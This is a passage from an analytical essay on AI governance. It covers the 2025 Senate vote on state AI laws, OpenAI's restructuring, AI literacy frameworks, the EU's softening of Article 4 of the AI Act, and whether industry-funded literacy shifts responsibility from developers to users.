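Regulators elsewhere have found discrimination that a company's own controls missed. Meta had restricted how employers could target job advertisements on Facebook, but its delivery algorithm, which decides who sees an advertisement, still showed jobs for mechanics almost only to men and jobs for preschool teachers almost only to women. Blasco-Arcas and Lee report that equality bodies in France and the Netherlands both ruled in 2025 that this was discrimination. Neither body could fine Meta, so they had little power to punish it.

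### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed the bill in May with a ten-year ban. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will do well with a clause like this, because it was a small part of a bill of more than 1,000 pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

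The people who did notice the ban had particular reasons to look. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected in a joint letter that it would stop them from protecting their residents. Hundreds of state legislators and 17 Republican governors also objected. These officials understood their own laws and powers, so they needed to know little about AI to see that Congress was about to take some of those powers away.

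The final dispute was over the wording of an exemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. Under the compromise, the ban would have lasted five years and spared laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics, including child safety groups, warned that companies could use this condition to defeat the laws the compromise was supposed to spare. Blackburn withdrew her support and sponsored the amendment that removed the ban.

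The Senate opposed the ban less strongly than the margin suggests. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason to defend it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The industry was also divided. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against a ten-year ban. Culpepper has found that business is weaker when divided. He also told Kempf that he suspects Amodei wants regulation on his own terms, which is a reason to read Anthropic's proposals as carefully as OpenAI's.

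The public seems to have influenced senators mainly through the risk of a backlash. Senators could expect voters to dislike a vote that looked like a favour to technology companies, particularly if children might suffer. Very few of those voters can have read the clause. The attorneys general, legislators and campaign groups had read it, and the senators' fear of voters gave these groups' objections weight.

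The ban's supporters tried again at the end of 2025 but failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

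In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and the fight over state laws had moved to the courts, with Colorado as the test case (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

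The Senate vote therefore gave the states more time but did not settle who may regulate AI. It may also have increased what the industry must accept in return for overriding state laws. In 2025 the industry would have got a ten-year ban on state regulation without any federal safety rules in exchange, whereas the 2026 draft offered a three-year ban and required audits.

### OpenAI's restructuring

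The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring depended even more on small groups of experts. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control of the company in exchange for shares.

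A charity cannot freely give up its assets or its purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this rule. OpenAI's nonprofit was registered in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could both go to court to stop the plan. A coalition of California charities and foundations asked Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025, law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees published an open letter urging both officials to intervene.

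OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025 on terms that both officials had negotiated:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
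- The Foundation's safety committee can order safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to how it is governed.

These terms address some of the questions that reveal whether an ethics office is only symbolic. They specify who can stop a product, and they give two public officials a reason to keep watching. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the terms took effect, so largely the same people ran the company and supervised it. The committee's chair sat only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who did the same. The new structure also removed the old limit on investors' profits, which was a loss for the campaigners. Whether the committee has real power will depend on whether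 it ever acts against the company's wishes.

Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much each opponent contributed. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI over the same plan, and Meta had also asked Bonta to block it. Both had commercial reasons to want a rival to struggle to raise money. OpenAI might have faced strong opposition even without the charities and the law professors, though its competitors' motives do not make the legal argument wrong.

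Culpepper's theory does not predict this result, because most voters paid little attention to charity law. Perhaps quiet politics favours whoever has expertise and access, which is usually business but need not be. Culpepper (2021) himself discusses research on Danish trade unions that do well when the public is not paying attention. In OpenAI's case, opponents who understood charity law could go to two officials with the power to say no.

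### Would distrust have been enough?

If the public contributed pressure and small groups contributed the knowledge, a public that distrusted AI companies without understanding them might have achieved as much. This is quite plausible for the Senate vote, because the senators had to choose between keeping a ban and removing it, and anyone who distrusted the industry would have wanted it removed. A few people still had to find the clause and explain what the "undue burden" condition would do, but a more knowledgeable public would probably have wanted the same vote.

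Distrust alone would have achieved much less in the OpenAI case. An angry public could have demanded that someone stop the company, but lawyers had to work out that two attorneys general could do so and what terms to ask for. Both officials are elected, so public feeling may have made them more willing to act, but it could not have supplied specific terms such as keeping the chair of the safety committee off the company's board.

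The 2026 House draft is even harder to judge, because it would suspend state laws but also subject AI companies to audits. Someone who distrusts every AI company may reject the bill because the companies want to be free of state laws, or support it because of the audits. To choose well, people need to know which state laws it would suspend and whether the auditors could see anything important. If constituents are angry but don't know these details, a legislator can vote either way and claim to have stood up to the industry.

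Culpepper accepts this division of labour. He told Kempf that popular outrage disciplines politicians, while the details come from "policy entrepreneurs", people who have often promoted a solution for years before anyone listened. He gave Grossmann the example of Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who campaigned for California's privacy law and then had to defend it against lobbyists after it passed. But a company can also have a bill ready when the public demands action. If nobody can tell a strong bill from a weak one, outrage may help pass the weak one, and the company will have used the public's distrust for ethics lobbying.

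Distrust also comes in different kinds. In surveys of 36,000 people in four countries, Culpepper and Lee separated the belief that the economy is rigged from the belief that politics has failed. People who believed the economy is rigged tended to dislike billionaires and large corporations but not small businesses, and Culpepper thinks their anger can support regulation. The belief that politics has failed includes the views that it does not matter who gets elected and that the mainstream news cannot be trusted. Someone with these views may distrust AI companies intensely, but will also ignore the reporter who exposes one and see no point in voting for the official who could punish it.

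People who distrust AI without knowing much about it also tend to focus on what they can see. Culpepper, who is running a survey on Americans' opinions of AI, told Kempf that people hate data centers and the secrecy agreements that some local governments sign with data center developers. This hostility can stop a data center, as it did in the November ballot measures, but it can't stop an AI developer from quietly dropping a safety test. Someone who knows that the test mattered has to notice that it is missing and tell an institution that can require the developer to restore it.

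## Who teaches AI literacy, what they leave out, and who carries the burden

People can notice that a safety test is missing only if they know that developers run such tests and can drop them. Few AI courses teach this. Most teach people to use AI well, and AI developers fund some of the largest courses.

### What the frameworks leave out

Schools and employers seldom design an AI course from scratch. They can follow a framework, which is a published list of what learners should know and be able to do. Lund and Teel compared four frameworks, published by the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO (the United Nations' education agency), and the European Commission jointly with the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). According to Lund and Teel, all four teach people to operate AI, judge its output and use it responsibly, but include nothing substantial on the politics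 of training data, taking part in governance, or the conditions under which AI is produced.

The comparison is one paragraph long, and Lund and Teel do not explain what they counted as substantial. They also concede that Penn State explicitly addresses equity, labour and democracy, so their verdict looks a little too sweeping.

The US Department of Labor's AI literacy framework of February 2026 has five content areas: understanding the principles of AI, exploring its uses, directing it effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. The last area covers the worker's behaviour, not the developer's. The European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for schools in May 2025 that covers engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Pupils discuss bias and other social effects, but they could do well in all four areas without comparing a company's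 promises with its conduct.

UNESCO's 2024 framework for students is stronger on developers' responsibility. One of its twelve competencies has students recognise that the decisions of AI's creators affect human rights and their own lives. Another treats accountability as a legal obligation of those who create AI and provide it to others, and a third concerns citizenship. A student who mastered these would be well prepared to answer an airline that blamed its chatbot, but would still need to learn how to check whether an ethics board has any power and how a company might work against a bill.

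Lund and Teel attribute the gap to the interests of those who write curricula, "typically the same institutions that create AI systems". This doesn't fit their own examples, because a labour department, a university and two international bodies do not sell chatbots. The Department of Labor wants people to find work. A public body that taught pupils to examine named companies could also expect complaints. Companies may still have had some indirect influence. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, supported the work on the Commission and OECD framework, and its donors include Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

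Lee (2025) divides AI literacy into the roles of user, developer and critic. All four frameworks prepare students to be users. UNESCO's framework also prepares some students to be developers, by having them build AI tools at its highest level. For the critic, the frameworks offer a good deal of ethics, but much of it concerns how students themselves should behave.

### A lesson on the three practices

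Lund and Teel would teach people to use AI for their own purposes, to question how it produces what it presents as knowledge, and to take part in governing it. They offer a theoretical framework without lesson plans, but they do describe an exercise called "counter-prompting", in which a student asks a chatbot for the dominant view on a controversial question, then for a dissenting view, and then for the perspectives missing from its training data.

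The first two answers could be instructive. The third is unreliable, because a chatbot normally has no inventory of its training data to consult and may produce a plausible answer anyway. Counter-prompting would be even less useful for investigating the developer, because the evidence of its conduct is in minutes, contracts and lobbying reports.

A teacher could instead build three lessons around the company that sells hiring software. In the lesson on ethics washing, students would get six of the company's promises and a folder of evidence. The company has kept three of the six. For instance, it promised that a board would review every release, and the minutes show that the board delayed one until engineers fixed a fault. It also promised independent audits, but a footnote lets it choose the auditor and keep the report secret. Students would earn as many marks for recognising a genuine promise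 as for spotting an empty one. The Irish greenwashing lesson, which gave people more practice with misleading claims than with honest ones, made them suspicious of honest companies too.

The lesson on lobbying would use the company's public statement on fair hiring, its letter to legislators about the audit bill, and a letter from its trade group. Students would have to decide whether the bill is good before accusing anyone, since opposing a bad bill is not ethics lobbying. Each student would then write to the committee about one clause, which would help keep the comment specific. Lund and Teel count public comments as a modest form of participation.

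To learn about responsibility shirking, students would read what the developer and the employer each said after hiring software rejected qualified applicants. They would list the decisions that led to the rejections and find out who made each one. In one version of the case, the employer would be mainly at fault because it set a cut-off score that the developer had warned against. Without this version, students might learn to blame the developer every time.

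All this might take three or four hours and needs no mathematics. Nobody has tested such a lesson, so it could fail as the Irish one did. Some parents would also call it political. Using an invented company would weaken that objection, but students would eventually have to practise on real ones.

### How Europe softened its duty

The European Union went further than any of these frameworks by making AI literacy a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. According to SAIG's compliance guide, it covered every organisation that provided or used AI, whatever the system's level of risk. The original text, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

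The article did not define "sufficient". A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements had the same duty as a bank that used AI to refuse loans, though the bank's staff presumably had to know more. Lawmakers changed the duty a few days before national authorities were due to start enforcing it in August 2026.

| Version of Article 4 | What companies must do | What public authorities must do |
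|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Ensure sufficient literacy among staff, as best they can | Nothing under this article |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing | Encourage companies to promote literacy |
| Parliament's amendments, March 2026 | Take steps to help improve staff literacy | Support literacy in the wider population and help companies |
| Final text, from July 2026 | Take measures to support staff literacy, with no particular level required | Help companies, publish examples and recommend common objectives |

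The Commission's version was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It would have ended the direct duty on companies, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament rejected this and adopted its own amendments on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, these amendments kept a softer duty on companies and asked the Commission and national governments to support AI literacy "within society and the wider population".

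The European Parliament approved the text it had agreed with national governments on 16 June. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July (AKOS, 2026). Cuatrecasas notes that the duty on companies follows Parliament's wording almost exactly. But the final Article 4 does not mention the wider population. Authorities must now help companies train their staff, a much narrower task. Elsewhere the Act still gives a board of national representatives some part in promoting public awareness of AI.

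Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The second phrase changes less than it seems to, because companies previously had only to do their best, not guarantee a result. The removal of the word "sufficient" matters more. Before, an inspector could have asked a hospital whether its staff knew enough to use its diagnostic software, but now the hospital can answer that it provided a webinar. A careless webinar may still break the law, since training must take account of what the staff already know, how they will use the system and which people it will affect.

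KI-Campus, a German platform for learning about AI, welcomes the result as a pragmatic adjustment in *EU AI Act* (2026). As a training provider, it stood to benefit if a duty to train people survived.

No version of Article 4 that became law has required anyone to teach the public. Job applicants are among the "affected persons" in the Act's definition of AI literacy, but Article 4 only requires employers to consider them when training their own staff. It doesn't require employers to tell applicants how the software ranks people or where they can complain.

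### Who wanted the change

The European Parliament and Council give their reasons in the regulation's preamble. They write that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company, and that data showed an extra burden, particularly on smaller ones. They do not identify the data there. They add that literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This resembles the usual argument for self-regulation, that companies ought to act anyway and the law need not require them to.

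Industry groups had asked for even less. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to keep the Commission's version, which would have freed companies from what the paper called "unspecified obligations". CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In March 2026 the German AI association KIBV (2026) wrote that several of the Commission's amendments, including the replacement of the "blanket" literacy duty, responded directly to positions it had advocated. This shows that KIBV wanted the change, but it does not prove that the Commission acted at its request, because a lobby group has reason to exaggerate its influence.

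Literacy does not seem to have been the industry's main concern. In June 2025, before the Commission made its proposal, two trade groups published long lists of demands, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) and Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025). Neither has a heading on literacy. Both groups put far more weight on delaying the rules for high-risk systems, ending the public register of such systems and keeping regulators away from source code.

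Lobbying is easier to trace in the Commission's parallel proposals on data protection. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the lobbying monitors Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares those proposals with the industry's own papers. In August 2025, for example, Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission later proposed a new ground for refusal, but it was abuse of the right to request data, not excessive effort. The comparison shows that both wanted to give companies more grounds to refuse requests, but not that one copied the other.

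Others defended the duty or objected to the Commission's process for changing the law. CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bars and law societies, urged lawmakers to keep the obligation to ensure sufficient literacy. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission had presented far-reaching changes as technical ones and had not carried out an impact assessment. An assessment could have tested the claim about the burden on small companies, which much of the case for a softer duty depends on.

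CCIA Europe's request was ordinary lobbying, because the group complained that a rule was costly and vague, and the rule was indeed vague. In its paper, the group correctly assured lawmakers that deployers of high-risk AI would still have to train their staff. But it also supported postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027, and lawmakers agreed. Despite this reassurance, an employer that screens applicants with AI therefore has only the softened duty for another year.

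### Who pays for the teaching

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three developers. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million, including $2 million in technical support and other resources, and Anthropic offered $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, or about $58 per teacher.

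The union negotiated sensible terms. Educators design and lead the training, the union owns the materials, and a course may use any company's tools. The lessons cover safety and privacy as well as practical skills. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, said the union made the first approach to the companies because nobody else was helping.

These terms determine who writes the lessons, but not whether any lesson will cover the sponsors. A union that hopes for another grant has reason to avoid the subject, even if no company asks it to. A unit on how Microsoft lobbies, what OpenAI has said in court about its users or how Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause would be strong evidence of independence, because a timid grantee would find it hard to include, while a unit on checking a chatbot's answers would be very little evidence, since every sponsor would be happy to pay for it.

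The companies promised the White House that they would help citizens understand AI's capabilities, limitations and impact. They may reasonably say that they are now keeping that promise, but a course on writing good prompts would fulfil only part of it.

Courses that receive public money can still leave out how to hold developers to account. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a technology consultancy, launched the free online course Elements of AI in 2018, hoping to reach 1% of Finns. The Finnish government later paid to have it translated into the EU's official languages, and more than a million people have enrolled. Five of the six chapters explain what AI is and how it works, and the last covers its effects on society. Someone could finish the course with a good understanding of neural networks but without knowing how to tell whether a developer keeps its promises. The university's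 separate course on the ethics of AI comes much closer to teaching this, with a chapter on who should be blamed when AI causes harm.

The best argument for partnership is that teachers need help now, few school districts can pay for it, and developers know their products better than anyone. Learners also have to practise on real systems. Parliament suggested public-private partnerships to help small companies train their staff.

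The case against partnership rests on what has happened when an industry teaches the public about its own products. In 2017 Google released Be Internet Awesome, a programme that teaches children to be safe online. Jonathan Seale and Nicole Schoenberger analysed it the following year and found that it focused on what users should do, ignored companies' role in protecting personal information, and presented Google as impartial and trustworthy. A child could learn from it to choose a strong password, which is useful, without learning that Google also collects data.

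Tobacco companies have funded anti-smoking campaigns both with and without control over them. Philip Morris paid for and controlled "Think. Don't Smoke", which may have backfired. Philip Morris and other cigarette companies also paid for "truth" under a legal settlement, but had no say in the advertisements. The settlement still barred the campaign from "vilification" of the companies. One of them, Lorillard, argued in court that the advertisements broke this rule, and the dispute lasted until 2006, when Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the company.

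So the terms of the funding matter more than its source. A fund that several developers had to pay into, and that none could cut off, would leave teachers freer than a grant that comes up for renewal. The fund's rules should also state that courses may examine the developers who pay into it. Otherwise, a future sponsor could make Lorillard's argument, or teachers could censor themselves to avoid it.

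### When literacy moves the burden

The most serious objection to relying on AI literacy is that it can shift responsibility from developers to users. A campaign that teaches people to check what a chatbot says also implies that checking is their job. If developers could prevent a harm but the public gets a course on avoiding it instead, that is responsibility shirking by the definition used so far, even if the lessons are useful.

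The objection applies even when developers mean well. Suppose a chatbot with ten million users has a dangerous fault, and each user could learn to avoid it in six minutes. Training them all would take a million hours of their time. If 20 engineers could remove the fault in a year, working 2,000 hours each, the repair would take 40,000 hours, one twenty-fifth of that time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which in this case is the developer. But the developer does not pay for the users' time, so without a law or a lawsuit it may prefer to train users instead of fixing the fault. These figures are invented, and for some faults the repair would take longer than the training.

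Literacy could also weaken claims against developers in court. In some American states, a product's design can be found defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. As people learn that chatbots make things up, they expect less of them, so a chatbot that would once have been found defective may no longer be. In the Walters case, ChatGPT's warnings about its own mistakes already counted in OpenAI's favour.

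Cigarette warnings told smokers something true and important, but what smokers knew also gave the companies a good deal of protection. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found that Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer after decades of smoking, was 80% responsible for her own illness. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in her family's case that the federal law requiring warnings on packets barred some claims that the companies should have warned smokers better.

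If safety depended on AI literacy, the burden would be unequal, and people with the least money and schooling would be the least protected. Lund and Teel point out that the best AI models go to those who can pay for them, that the ability to question a model's output tends to come with education, and that many people in poorer countries and rural areas lack a reliable internet connection. Literacy also would not protect a job applicant from software that only the employer sees.

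There is some experimental evidence that offering a small remedy can reduce support for a larger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on climate policy in 2019. Support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default, a much milder measure. The researchers thought the milder measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When people learned how little it would achieve, the option no longer reduced support for the tax in the same way. The experiments did not test education or AI policy, but a government that announces an AI literacy campaign could offer the same false hope.

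Defenders of AI literacy can reply that it supports law and does not replace it. A legislature will not pass a law that nobody wants, and regulators cannot enforce one unless someone understands the product. Users also have to take some precautions themselves, whatever the law requires of developers, since no developer can stop a lawyer from filing a brief he has not checked.

The regulation that softened Article 4 also puts a burden on developers, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers developers who never intended such images if their systems foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards, and developers must allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Lawmakers made developers responsible for what their systems can easily do, rather than paying for a campaign advising women to be careful with their photographs. Literacy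 is still necessary, because an inspector has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate and a victim has to know that she can complain.

The reply succeeds only where the law exists. Outsiders can look for signs of whether literacy programmes are supporting the law or replacing it, such as the timing of reforms. If a government expands literacy programmes while removing duties from developers, the programmes are probably replacing legal protection. Europe's 2026 reform does not fit this pattern well, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, softened the literacy duty and dropped the proposal to teach the wider population. Apart from the new ban, Europeans got less legal protection and less literacy teaching.

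Court filings are also worth watching for signs that developers are using public education as a defence, as the cigarette companies did. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies on its terms of use, and developers could start to argue that everyone knows chatbots are unreliable.

Reading a course's materials may be a faster way to tell whether it supports the law. A course that does will explain what developers owe the public and where to report a harm, as well as what learners should do for themselves. UNESCO's framework does part of this, but Google's programme for children did not.

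Researchers could also measure the effect directly. They would randomly assign pupils to a literacy course or an unrelated one, then describe a harm that the developer, the employer and the user could each have helped to prevent. Pupils would rate each party's responsibility separately, rather than dividing a fixed total among them, and say whether they supported specific legal duties for developers. The course would have done no harm if it made pupils expect more of themselves without expecting less of the developer. If it reduced support for the duties, it would be serving developers' interests, regardless of who funded it.
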